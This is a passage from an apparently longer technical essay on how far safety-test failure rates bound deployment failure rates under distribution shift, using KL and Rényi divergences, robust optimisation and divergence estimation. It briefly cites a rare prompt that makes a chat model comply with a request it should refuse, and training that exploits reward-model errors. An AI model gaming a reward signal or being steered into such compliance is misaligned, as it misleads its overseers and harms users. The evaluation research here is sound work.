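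P(x) = r Q(x) if x fails, and P(x) = Q(x) × (1 − rQ(A))/(1 − Q(A)) otherwise,

with r = ((e^((α−1)δ) − 1)/Q(A))^(1/α).

To check that this P stays within the permitted divergence, split E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α] into two parts. The failing cases contribute r^α Q(A), which is e^((α−1)δ) − 1 by the choice of r. The other cases have become less likely, so they contribute at most 1. The total is at most e^((α−1)δ), and the divergence is therefore at most δ. (The construction needs r to be at least 1, so δ cannot be extremely small, and rQ(A) to be at most 1, since it is a probability.)

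The deployment failure rate is then

P(A) = rQ(A) = (e^((α−1)δ) − 1)^(1/α) × Q(A)^((α−1)/α).

This differs from the upper limit only by the "− 1". For a Rényi divergence of order 2 equal to 1 nat and Q(A) = 1/10,000, the adversary makes each failing case about 131 times as likely and reaches a failure rate of 1.31%, about 80% of the 1.65% upper limit from Hölder's inequality.

The adversary can close the remaining gap to the numerical limits. The P in this example has an order-2 divergence of 0.990 nats, and using the full 1 nat permitted raises the failure rate to 1.32%, the limit from the two-outcome inequality. The adversary can reach the limit at every order by giving all failing cases one density ratio and all other cases another. The verdict then carries all the information about which distribution a case came from, so the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. With a KL divergence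 of 1 nat, the adversary can multiply the failure rate by 1,555, to 15.5%.

The earlier example of the unusual request is a worst case of this sort, with r = 1,000. Solving the KL inequality with the example's divergence of 0.059 nats and Q(A) = 1/100,000 gives a limit of exactly 1%, which is the true deployment rate.

### When the shift has nothing to do with failures

Deployment traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The bounds cannot account for this because their only inputs are the test failure rate and the divergence.

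Suppose that the model in the three-prompt example fails 1 test in 10,000. If all the failures are on coding requests, which are equally common in both settings, the deployment failure rate is also 1 in 10,000. If they are all on homework questions, the rate halves, and if they are all on medicines questions, it triples to 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, the highest rate possible. The maximum divergence gives a limit of exactly 0.03%, but the KL divergence of 0.191 nats gives 3.8% and the order-2 divergence of 0.405 nats gives 0.72%. Each of these two higher limits is reached by some deployment distribution at that divergence from Q, but not by this one.

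Randomness in the model's replies can make the bounds even more pessimistic. To reach the bounds, the adversary needs prompts on which the model is almost certain to fail. If the model instead failed on every prompt with the same probability of 1 in 10,000, no change in the prompts could alter the failure rate, however large the divergence. Real models lie between these extremes. A developer who knew how g(x) varied across prompts could derive tighter bounds, but this requires much more information than one failure rate and one divergence.

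### Tolerated divergence

A developer usually has a maximum acceptable failure rate, t, and wants to know how different deployment can be before the test result no longer guarantees it. The tolerated divergence is the largest divergence at which the guarantee still holds. Setting p = t in the two-outcome divergence gives it directly:

- KL: t ln(t/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))
- Order 2: ln(1 + (t − q)²/(q(1 − q)))
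- Order infinity: ln(t/q)

The order-2 formula uses the chi-squared divergence between two verdicts, which is (t − q)²/(q(1 − q)). The simpler formulas for KL and order 2 cannot guarantee a rate of 1 in 1,000, because even at zero divergence they give limits of 7.5% and 1% respectively.

The middle column below gives the largest divergence at which a test failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still guarantees at most 1 failure in 1,000 in deployment. The last column gives the test failure rate needed for the same guarantee if the divergence is 1 nat.

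| Order | Tolerated divergence (nats) | Test failure rate needed at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0014 | about 1 in 10^438 |
| 2 | 0.0081 | about 1 in 1.7 million |
| ∞ | 2.30 | about 1 in 2,700 |

By the rule of three, establishing the failure rate needed for the Rényi divergence of order infinity would take about 8,200 test prompts without a failure. Order 2 would take about 5.2 million. No amount of testing could establish the rate needed for KL.

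The KL tolerance is small because the dangerous change affects little of the traffic. In the worst case, failures rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of all cases, and each failing case becomes ten times likelier. The failures contribute 0.001 × ln 10, or 0.0023 nats, to the average log density ratio. All other cases become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.0009. A tenfold rise in failures can therefore produce a divergence of just 0.0014 nats, and any larger KL divergence allows a rise of more than tenfold. Even the three-prompt example has a KL divergence about 136 times this tolerance.

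The problem gets worse as failures get rarer. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably miss it, and a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain it about a hundred times. Suppose a developer had somehow established a failure rate of 1 in a billion and wanted to guarantee at most 1 in a hundred million in deployment. This is again a tenfold margin, but the KL tolerance falls to 0.000000014 nats and the order-2 tolerance to 0.00000008. The tolerance at order infinity is still ln 10, or 2.30 nats, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

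At every order, a test set can also be too small to leave any tolerance for divergence. A run with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper limit of nearly 0.6% on the failure rate. This exceeds 1 in 1,000, so the result could not support the guarantee even if the test and deployment distributions were identical.

### Worst cases over a ball of distributions

A divergence ball is the set of all distributions within a given divergence of Q. The numerical limits above are the highest failure rates within such balls. Operations researchers have studied similar worst cases for decades in distributionally robust optimisation. A decision-maker who does not know the true distribution defines a set of plausible ones, finds each option's highest expected loss over that set, and chooses the option for which this loss is lowest.

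*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of distributions that match them includes many implausible ones. Later researchers instead used a ball around a reference distribution, typically that of the observed data, and could shrink the ball as more data arrived. Kuhn and colleagues call the search for the worst distribution under a fixed decision "nature's subproblem". Someone evaluating a finished model only has to solve this subproblem, because the model is fixed and the loss is 1 on a case where it fails and 0 otherwise.

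Control engineers also have to choose a divergence. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) study the "perturbed risk level", the failure rate that a system must achieve under a reference distribution to guarantee a chosen rate for every distribution in a ball around it. The last column of the table above gives perturbed risk levels for a guarantee of 1 in 1,000. In one comparison, Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each divergence, they found the reference distribution that needed the smallest ball to cover all 25.

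When the ball limited the largest density ratio, the system needed a failure rate of 0.49% under the reference distribution to guarantee a rate of at most 1% throughout the ball. The required rate was 0.03% with the chi-squared divergence, and the paper gives it as 0 for KL. Of the measures compared, the largest density ratio was the best for any guaranteed rate below 40%.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues argue in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) that it is often unrealistic to assume the density ratio is bounded. They examine a model of battery lifetimes based on 124 recorded failures, very few of them early. An engineer might reasonably worry that early failures are more common than the model implies. But if the true density falls more slowly than the model's as lifetimes approach zero, the density ratio is unbounded and the maximum divergence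 is infinite.

Their alternative is to set a separate limit on the Rényi divergence at each of a range of orders. These limits allow large density ratios but control how quickly they become rare. They agree that KL is the wrong measure for rare events, because it controls only the average of the log density ratio. Atar and colleagues had similarly found that the standard duality between KL and exponential averages is useful for ordinary probabilities but not for rare ones.

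Safety testers can choose the test distribution Q, whereas the battery engineers cannot. Heinlein and colleagues also treat the reference distribution as a design choice. The one that minimised the largest density ratio had a standard deviation of 2.03, larger than that of any of the 25 distributions it had to cover. When half the test set is red-team prompts and half is random draws from deployment, as in the earlier example, the order-infinity bound gives P(A) ≤ 2Q(A), whatever the red team chose. Broadening the test is therefore a practical way to limit the density ratio if the developer can sample from deployment or something very close to it.

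### Stability and the s-value

Using a ball requires choosing its radius, and few people have any intuition for whether next year's users will be 0.01 or 1 nat away from this year's. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that it is easier to choose an acceptable level of performance. They define a system's "stability" as the smallest KL divergence at which its average loss can reach a chosen threshold. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, stability is the tolerated divergence for KL. They motivate the measure with two models that predict people's use of healthcare, which were almost equally accurate on fresh data from 2015 but differed sharply in accuracy in later years.

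Finding the smallest shift looks difficult, since it means searching over every possible distribution, but a classical result reduces the search to one number, λ. For a cost Z and threshold t, the stability is the largest value over λ of

λt − ln E_Q[e^(λZ)].

For a pass-or-fail verdict, E_Q[e^(λZ)] is 1 − q + qe^λ, and the largest value of λt − log E_Q[e^(λZ)] over λ is exactly kl(t||q). The distribution that attains this value reweights each case under Q in proportion to e^(λZ). Failing cases therefore gain a factor of e^λ relative to the others, as in the construction of Mansour and colleagues. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, this factor is almost exactly 10.

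Namkoong and colleagues estimate stability by replacing the average under Q with the average over the test sample. This doesn't work when a safety test finds no failures, because every observed loss is zero. The expression then reduces to λt, which grows without limit as λ increases, so the estimated tolerance is infinite. The developer has to replace the observed rate of zero with an upper confidence limit for Q(A). With 30,000 prompts and no failures, the tolerance for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is then 0.0014 nats.

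Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. They look for the smallest shift in the data that would overturn a statistical finding, for example by reducing an average effect to zero. If that shift has a KL divergence of D, the s-value is e^(−D), so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. They demonstrate this on Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same fitted slope and the same p-value. The s-values for the slope were 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the four results differed greatly in how easily a shift in the data could overturn them.

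If a safety test finds that the failure rate is below t, the smallest shift that overturns this finding is kl(t||q), where q is the measured rate. With a measured rate of 1 in 10,000, the finding "below 1 in 1,000" has an s-value of e^(−0.0014), or 0.9986. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which means that a shift of less than 0.51 nats could overturn the finding. By that standard, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 would support only the claim that the deployment rate is below about 9%. They base the 0.6 threshold on experience and say that it should generally depend on how much shift one expects. A developer with good evidence that deployment closely resembles the test could reasonably accept a higher s-value.

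A directional s-value considers only shifts that change the distribution of one chosen variable and keep the distribution of everything else the same for each value of that variable. Suppose that the three prompts of the earlier example are whole topics, and that the model fails only on medicines, on 1 question in 1,000. Medicines make up a tenth of the test, so Q(A) is 1 in 10,000. If only the mix of topics changes, P(A) cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, because that is the rate even when every user asks about medicines. A guarantee of at most 1 in 1,000 therefore holds for any change in the mix, whereas for unrestricted shifts it holds only up to a divergence of 0.0014 nats. This relies on users asking the same kinds of medicines questions as the test contains. If all the failures come from one rare kind of medicines question, and that kind becomes more common, the failure rate can rise past 1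 in 1,000 even though the mix of topics stays the same.

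## What different Rényi orders see in rare cases

For the same divergence in nats, a higher Rényi order gives a much tighter upper bound on failures in deployment. But for a given pair of distributions, the divergence grows with the order, sometimes from near zero to infinity. The growth comes from cases that are much rarer in testing than in deployment.

### A slice that the test almost never reaches

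Suppose that one kind of request, called the slice, makes up 1 in 1,000 deployment cases but only 1 in 10 million test cases. Otherwise the two distributions are the same, so the density ratio is 10,000 inside the slice and about 0.999 outside it. The model always fails on the slice and never fails elsewhere, so its true deployment failure rate is 0.1%.

The KL divergence is an average over deployment cases, and the slice has a weight of only 0.001 in it:

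0.001 × ln 10,000 + 0.999 × ln 0.999 = 0.0092 − 0.0010 = 0.0082 nats.

The order-2 divergence uses the average of the squared ratio over test cases:

10,000²/10,000,000 + 0.998 = 10.998,

and ln 10.998 is 2.40 nats. The slice is a ten-millionth of the test, yet it contributes 10 of the 10.998. The maximum divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

| Order | Divergence (nats) | Slice's share of E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α] |
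|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.00098 | 0.001% |
| 1 (KL) | 0.0082 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.40 | 91% |
| 3 | 5.76 | 99.999% |
| ∞ | 9.21 | 100% (in the limit) |

The slice and the rest of the traffic contribute equally at order 1.75. Above that, for a slice with deployment share s and density ratio r, the divergence is close to

ln r − ln(1/s)/(α − 1).

A rarer slice therefore noticeably affects the divergence only at a higher order. If the slice were a thousand times rarer in both settings, the ratio would still be 10,000, but the slice would not make up half of the average until the order reached 2.5.

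*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates a rare slice's contribution to KL as s ln r. The logarithm has no upper limit, so even a rare slice can raise KL substantially if the ratio r is extreme enough. In one of the paper's examples, a search program looked for strings that a reward model (a program that scores a language model's replies) would rate highly. The best string had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the chat model Llama 2. A model that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2. If it produced the string one time in a million, the KL divergence would be only about 0.0013 nats, while the maximum divergence would be about 1,326 nats.

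### Which order gives the lowest limit

If the developer knew that Q(A) was exactly 1 in 10 million, solving the two-outcome inequality would give a limit of 0.1% at every order. The limit would be the same because the failures coincide with the slice, so the pass-or-fail result contains all the information about how the distributions differ. Even the simpler order-2 formula would give 0.105%.

A real developer would know much less about Q(A). After 30,000 test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on Q(A) is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the true rate. The first row of the table below shows what each order guarantees at that limit, and the other rows show the guarantees at smaller upper limits, with the same two distributions throughout. The second column gives the highest deployment failure rate that this pair of distributions allows, whatever the model fails on.

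| Limit on Q(A) | Highest possible P(A) | Order 1/2 | KL | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.33% | 3.2% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.32% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.098% | 0.066% | 0.010% | 0.001% |

In the first row, order infinity guarantees nothing because it limits only the largest ratio of deployment to test probability. Failures in up to 1 in 10,000 test cases could all become 10,000 times more likely. The KL divergence of 0.0082 nats rules this out, because a change that large would require 9.21 nats. Low orders mainly reflect how much traffic has shifted, which in this example is only a thousandth.

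The ranking reverses in the last row. Failures there are much rarer in testing than the slice is, so all of them could lie inside it and become 10,000 times more likely. The maximum divergence gives exactly the highest possible rate, while KL and order 1/2 are too small to be very informative about events this rare.

Birrell and colleagues find a similar crossover when they compare a KL bound with several Rényi bounds. Each Rényi bound is lower than the KL bound for rare enough events and higher for more typical ones. In the slice example, the crossover comes where the limit on Q(A) equals the slice's share of the test. To benefit from a high order, a developer must therefore show that the test failure rate is very low and that the divergence is finite.

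### Ratios with no largest value

Some pairs of distributions have a small KL divergence and an infinite divergence at higher orders. Suppose that one coordinate of a prompt's embedding has a normal distribution with mean 0, and that its variance is 1 in testing and 2 in deployment. The KL divergence is

(2 − 1 − ln 2)/2 = 0.153 nats,

which is less than that of the three-prompt example. The density ratio at x is e^(x²/4)/√2. At order 2, squaring it gives e^(x²/2)/2, which rises exactly as fast as the test density falls. Every further unit of x therefore adds the same amount, about 0.2, to the average. There is no end to x, so the average is infinite.

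The formula for normal distributions in van Erven and Harremoës shows where this happens in general. If deployment has the larger variance, the divergence is finite only below the order

σ_P²/(σ_P² − σ_Q²),

where σ_P² and σ_Q² are the variances in deployment and testing. For variances of 2 and 1 this cut-off is order 2. The divergence is 0.35 nats at order 1.5, 0.93 at order 1.9 and still only 1.98 at order 1.99, so a moderate value just below the cut-off gives little warning. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the cut-off is order 11.

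If the variance were instead 2 in testing and 1 in deployment, the density ratio would never exceed √2, and the maximum divergence would be only 0.35 nats. In this case, every order is finite when testing covers a wider range of inputs than users send, but some orders are infinite when it covers a narrower range.

As another example, suppose session lengths are exponentially distributed, with an average of 10 minutes in testing and 11 in deployment. The KL divergence is 0.0047 nats and the order-2 divergence is 0.010, but the divergence is infinite from order 11 upwards. If the deployment average were 20 minutes, the KL divergence would be 0.31 nats and the order-2 divergence would be infinite. A session of more than 100 minutes would then be about 150 times more likely in deployment than in testing. Birrell and colleagues study this type of shift, in which the probability that the ratio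 exceeds r falls as a power of r.

In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) summarise such tails by a single number, k. They study variational inference, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a simpler approximation. They draw cases from the approximation, calculate the density ratios and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest ratios. The fitted shape parameter k indicates that the Rényi divergence is finite for orders below 1/k, so a k above 0.5 means that the divergence of order 2 is infinite. In the example of 10- and 11-minute sessions, k is 1/11.

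They also prove that k for a single variable is never larger than k for all the variables together. Prompt length, topic and language could therefore each have a finite order-2 divergence even if the divergence between their joint distributions is infinite.

Real prompts have limited length, so they form a finite set, and the density ratio has a maximum if absolute continuity holds. This is little reassurance, because the ratio in the Llama 2 example was about e^1326. A large or infinite divergence also doesn't show that the unusual cases are dangerous because, as Birrell and colleagues point out, Rényi divergences depend only on how often the ratio exceeds each level, not on which prompts make it do so.

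### Minimising over orders

A developer who knows the divergence at several orders does not have to pick one in advance. The bound at each order is valid, so the lowest of them is valid too. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, make this the basis of their bound:

ln(P(A)/Q(A)) ≤ the minimum over α > 1 of [((α − 1)/α) × D_α(P||Q) + (1/α) × ln(1/Q(A))].

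Here Q is the true model and P is the reference model, and the divergence is scaled differently. The divergence term grows with the order. The other term is larger for rarer events, and it falls as the order rises. The best order balances the two, so it depends on Q(A) as well as on the distributions.

Dupuis and colleagues also show how to find it. Multiply each test probability by (dP/dQ)^α and rescale the results to add up to 1. Call the new distribution Q_α. At α = 0 it is the evaluation distribution, at α = 1 it is the deployment distribution, and as α rises further it exaggerates the difference between them. The best order is the α at which

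D(Q_α||Q) = ln(1/Q(A)),

and the bound then becomes P(A) ≤ e^(−D(Q_α||P)). The right side of the condition is itself a KL divergence: it is how far the test distribution moves if one keeps only the failing cases. The method therefore exaggerates the shift until Q_α is as far from Q as the failing cases are.

For the normal distributions with variances 1 and 2, Q_α is a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − α/2). If Q(A) is 1 in 10,000, then ln(1/Q(A)) is 9.21, and the condition gives a variance of 22.5 and an order of 1.91. At this order, P(A) is at most 1.98%. KL gives a limit of 3.2%, and order 2 gives no limit because the divergence is infinite. The highest possible failure rate for this pair is 0.59%, which occurs if the model fails on exactly the most extreme values of x.

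The formula gives a limit below 100% only if the KL divergence D(P||Q) is less than ln(1/Q(A)), which is 9.21 nats for a test failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 requires a much smaller divergence.

Minimising this formula does not always give the tightest available bound. In the slice example with Q(A) at most 1 in 10,000, its lowest value is 2.8%, at order 1.8, while the KL inequality gives 0.33%. The formula leaves out the contribution of cases that pass, which matters when the divergence is small. Birrell and colleagues recommend calculating both bounds and using the smaller, since this takes little extra work. Solving the two-outcome inequality at each order is better still, lowering the limit for the normal pair to 1.4%, near order 1.8. The search can then also include orders below 1, which give the lowest limits in the slice example.

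The search requires knowing the divergence at many orders, or equivalently the full distribution of the density ratio. A developer who has only an upper bound on KL cannot do this search, because the Rényi divergence can still be infinite at every order above 1.

### Failures that need many unlikely steps

Some failures become exponentially less likely as a task gets longer, for example when they require an agent to make many small errors in the same direction. Atar and colleagues used Rényi divergence because its bounds scale in the same way, whereas KL bounds do not.

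Suppose a task has n independent steps, and some measured feature of each step is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is 0 in testing and 0.316 in deployment, so the KL divergence per step is 0.05 nats and the order-2 Rényi divergence is 0.1 nats. Both add across steps. Suppose also that the task fails with probability e^(−n/2) in testing.

| Steps | Q(A) | KL limit | Order-2 limit | Limit at the best order, 3.16 |
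|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 in a billion | 11.8% | 0.034% | 0.0087% |
| 80 | 4 × 10^−18 | 10.9% | 0.000011% | 0.00000076% |

Doubling the number of steps makes failure in testing hundreds of millions of times rarer, yet the KL limit hardly changes. It can never fall below 10%, the ratio of the KL divergence per step (0.05) to the drop in the log failure probability per step (0.5), because an adversary limited only by KL could leave 90% of tasks unchanged and make the rest fail. That change would far exceed the divergence allowed at order 2, because it multiplies the probability of the failing tasks by an enormous factor.

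In this example, the best order also gives the correct exponential rate. If the model fails when the average of the feature is unusually high, the deployment failure rate and the optimised bound both fall like e^(−0.234n).

Atar and colleagues give a lower limit alongside the upper one, using the divergence in the other direction. For 40 steps, the lower limit on P(A) at the best order is about 9 × 10^−16. The range is wide because we cannot tell from the divergences whether the shift makes the failure more or less likely. If the model fails when the average is unusually low, the same shift makes deployment safer than the test.

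### When the size of the harm matters

The harm from a single failure may have no upper limit, unlike a failure rate, which cannot exceed 100%. An agent that handles payments, for example, could lose one dollar or a million. Kwa and colleagues prove that when an unbounded quantity like this is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn a high score from a reward model. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to keep training from exploiting errors in the score.

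To see how their proof works, suppose that in testing the probability of a loss above x dollars is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so the average loss is 2 dollars. If the probability of a loss above a million dollars then rises from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, the average rises by about 20 dollars, to eleven times its original value, because losses above a million average two million. The KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Raising the probability of a loss above a billion dollars to 1 in 100 million instead also adds about 20 dollars to the average, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0000002 nats. The order-2 divergence is ln 101, or 4.6 nats, in both cases.

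The result does not hold if the reference distribution is light-tailed, meaning that large values become exponentially rare. In that case, a small KL divergence does keep the average close to its original value. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, and most of their tests suggested light tails. They also note that a bounded score prevents the problem. A safety judge's harm rating from 0 to 10 is bounded, but it gives every harm beyond the top of the scale the same score.

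Engineers and insurers face a similar problem when they estimate events more extreme than any in their data, such as a wind speed that a city will exceed once in 1,000 years. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, study how heavy the tail can become within a divergence ball. If the reference probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), then at orders above 1 the worst-case probability falls roughly like x^(−a(α−1)/α), so order 2 halves the exponent. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) gives the same result for the chi-squared divergence. In a KL ball, the worst-case probability falls only like 1/ln x, however small the ball is.

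In the dollar example, the reference probability of losing more than $1 million is 1 in a trillion. That probability can rise to 0.47% within a KL ball of 0.1 nats, but only to about 1 in 3 million within an order-2 Rényi ball of the same size.

Blanchet and Murthy use the order to set how pessimistic the analysis is. Analysts with less confidence in the fitted tail can choose an order closer to 1. Blanchet and Murthy suggest matching the worst-case tail to the statistical uncertainty in the fitted one. If the fitted tail exponent is 3 but the data are also consistent with 2.5, order 6 is suitable because it multiplies the exponent by 5/6, giving 2.5.

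The order of the divergence determines which types of tail the analysis considers, whatever the size of the ball. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove that any type of heavier tail at a finite divergence from the reference also appears at arbitrarily small divergences. Mixing a small enough proportion of the heavy-tailed distribution into the reference keeps the type of tail and makes the divergence as small as one likes.

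For some reference distributions, no order works well. Kruse and colleagues give the example of the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. Its tail is heavier than an exponential's but lighter than a power law's. Every KL ball around it contains distributions with an infinite average, so the worst-case average is useless as a bound. At any fixed order above 1, the ball excludes power laws, and its heaviest-tailed members are lognormals with a somewhat larger variance. Limited data often cannot distinguish a lognormal tail from a power law, so Kruse and colleagues construct divergences between KL and the higher orders that allow heavier types of tail while keeping the worst-case average finite.

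## Estimating a divergence from samples

The bounds so far assume the divergence is known. In practice, a developer must estimate it from test prompts drawn from Q and, at best, some conversations drawn from P. To apply a test result to deployment, the developer needs an upper confidence limit on D(P||Q), a number computed from the samples that is at least as large as the true divergence 95% of the time. For KL and all higher orders, no method gives a finite limit without assumptions about P and Q. Many estimators still return a number, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about cases that are rare in testing.

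### Why no upper limit exists

Suppose Q is continuous, such as a distribution of prompt embeddings. Choose a region B that has positive probability in deployment but a probability of only 1 in 10 billion in testing. Let Q′ be Q with B removed and the remaining probability rescaled to total 1. B has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q′, so absolute continuity fails and D(P||Q′) is infinite. But a sample of 30,000 prompts from Q misses B with probability 99.9997%, and a sample that misses B has exactly the same distribution as a sample from Q′.

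A method that gives a valid 95% limit for every pair of distributions must return infinity at least 95% of the time for P and Q′. The data for P and Q are almost the same, so it must return infinity almost as often for them too, even if P and Q are identical. A larger test sample does not help, because B can be arbitrarily small, and neither does more deployment data, because P is the same in both cases.

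The same argument works for text prompts, which can be listed, when we change P. If one deployment conversation in 10 billion begins with a prompt that the test could never produce, the KL divergence is infinite, and no sample of realistic size will reveal this.

A region this rare in deployment is harmless by itself, since it can add at most 1 in 10 billion to the failure rate. A more worrying construction divides the space of prompts into a trillion cells and compares two situations. In the first, P and Q are identical and every cell is equally likely. In the second, a random half of the cells occur only in testing and the other half only in deployment. With 30,000 prompts from each distribution, the chance that at least two prompts share a cell is about 0.2% in either situation. If none do, the samples look the same in both. Yet the two failure rates are equal in the first situation, while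 in the second the divergence is infinite at every order and the model could pass every test and fail in every deployment case.

Ruling out the second situation requires an assumption about similar prompts, for example that the density ratio changes only gradually between them. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses a related example, a histogram with arbitrarily many bars, to show that no estimator works uniformly well for all continuous distributions.

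Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, prove that every estimator of KL has an infinite worst-case mean squared error, whatever the sample sizes, even if only two outcomes are possible and absolute continuity holds. In their example, P gives each outcome a probability of one half. The first outcome has a probability of 1/(2s) under one candidate for Q and e^(−s) under another. With s = 500, these probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 10^217, and the KL divergences are 2.8 and 249 nats. A sample of 1,000 test cases from the first candidate has a 37% chance of not including the first outcome, and a sample from the second practically always lacks it. A developer whose sample lacks that outcome therefore cannot reliably tell whether the divergence is 2.8 or 249 nats.

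Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) independently reach the same result in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*. They explain that when a probability is close to zero, a small change in it can change the divergence enormously while changing the data only slightly.

If the first outcome never appears in 1,000 test cases, its test probability is at most about 0.3% by the rule of three, so the KL divergence is at least 2.2 nats. The probability could be far smaller, so the sample gives no upper limit on the divergence.

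### Lower limits stop at ln N

McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a high-confidence lower bound on KL that is valid for all distributions will usually be below ln N, where N is the number of samples from Q. This holds even if the developer knows P exactly.

The proof mixes a little deployment traffic into the test distribution. Let Q̃ be the distribution that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. No case is more than N times as likely under P as under Q̃, so D(P||Q̃) is at most ln N. A valid 95% lower limit can therefore exceed ln N in at most 5% of samples from Q̃. For N of at least 2, at least a quarter of samples of N cases from Q̃ contain no draws from P, and those samples are distributed exactly like samples from Q. A limit that exceeded ln N in more than 20% of samples from Q would therefore exceed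 it in more than 5% of samples from Q̃, so it would not be valid.

ln N is 6.25 nats for the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 10.3 nats for 30,000 prompts. Certifying a divergence of 20 nats would take about 485 million prompts. Even if a red-team set's true divergence from deployment is infinite, its certified divergence could therefore never exceed a few nats.

For deciding whether a test result transfers, the ln N ceiling matters less than the missing upper limit. A KL tolerance can be as small as 0.0014 nats, so a lower limit of 0.01 nats would be enough to show that the KL bound cannot give the desired guarantee. Showing that the guarantee holds would require an upper limit.

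### What a cap on the density ratio makes possible

Estimation becomes possible if one assumes that no case is more than f times as likely in deployment as in testing. For a list of k possible cases, with m samples from deployment and n from testing, Bu and colleagues show that the best estimator's mean squared error on the hardest pair of distributions is, up to a constant factor,

(k/(m ln k) + kf/(n ln k))² + (ln f)²/m + f/n,

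provided that the samples are large enough and some technical conditions hold. The squared term comes from bias, mainly because many cases are too rare to count accurately, and the others come from random variation between samples.

The cap also matters for other divergences. Han and colleagues derive the sample sizes needed for KL, the chi-squared divergence χ² and the squared Hellinger distance. The table applies their formulas to a list of 1,000 topics and a cap of 100. The formulas omit constant factors, so actual samples must be large compared with these numbers.

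| Quantity | Deployment samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance (gives order 1/2) | 145 | 145 |
| KL | 145 | 14,500 |
| χ² (gives order 2) | 10,000 | 1.4 million |

The squared Hellinger distance needs no cap, because a very rare test case can change it only slightly. A developer with a short, fixed list of topics can therefore get an upper limit on the divergence of order 1/2 from samples alone. But the number of samples needed grows with the length of the list, and a list of all possible prompts is far too long. The last row may exaggerate the difficulty of order 2, because the logarithm in the Rényi divergence reduces the effect of an error in a large χ².

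For KL, the assumption is partly circular. Bu and colleagues note that capping the density ratio at f is the same as capping the maximum divergence at ln f. A developer who could justify the cap would already have the guarantee P(A) ≤ f × Q(A). The main uncertainty for a safety test is often whether deployment contains requests that the test hardly ever produces, although Bu and colleagues consider a cap reasonable in practical applications.

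An estimate of KL can still improve on a crude cap. Suppose that f is 100 and the model passes 30,000 test prompts without a failure. The order-infinity bound then limits P(A) to 1%. To lower this limit to 0.1% using KL, the developer must show that the divergence is below 0.0014 nats. The developer would need about 50 million test prompts and 11 million deployment prompts for each of the last two terms of the error formula to correspond to an error of 0.0014 nats, ignoring the constant factor. These figures are for the hardest pairs of distributions, and nearly identical pairs should need fewer prompts.

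A developer with that many deployment prompts could more simply run the model on 30,000 of them. If it passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on P(A), with no need for a divergence. Estimating the divergence is more attractive if one estimate can be reused for many models, or if privacy rules leave the developer with only topic labels or embeddings of real prompts.

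### Counts

The simplest estimator counts how often each prompt or topic occurs in each sample and puts the observed proportions into the divergence formula. If anything in the deployment sample is missing from the test sample, the estimate is infinite. This nearly always happens with free text, because two users seldom write exactly the same prompt.

Bu and colleagues avoid an infinite estimate by adding a constant to every test count. Han and colleagues instead change a test count from zero to one if the case appears in the deployment sample. Both methods assign a probability to cases about which the test sample contains almost no information.

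In the earlier example of a rare slice, one kind of request made up 1 in 1,000 deployment cases but only 1 in 10 million test cases. Suppose that a sample of 30,000 deployment prompts contains 30 of these requests and a sample of 30,000 test prompts contains none. With the prompts sorted into "slice" and "everything else", the estimates depend on the added constant as follows:

| Added to each test count | KL | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
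|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.028 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 1.39 | 8.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0116 | 5.71 | 12.6 |
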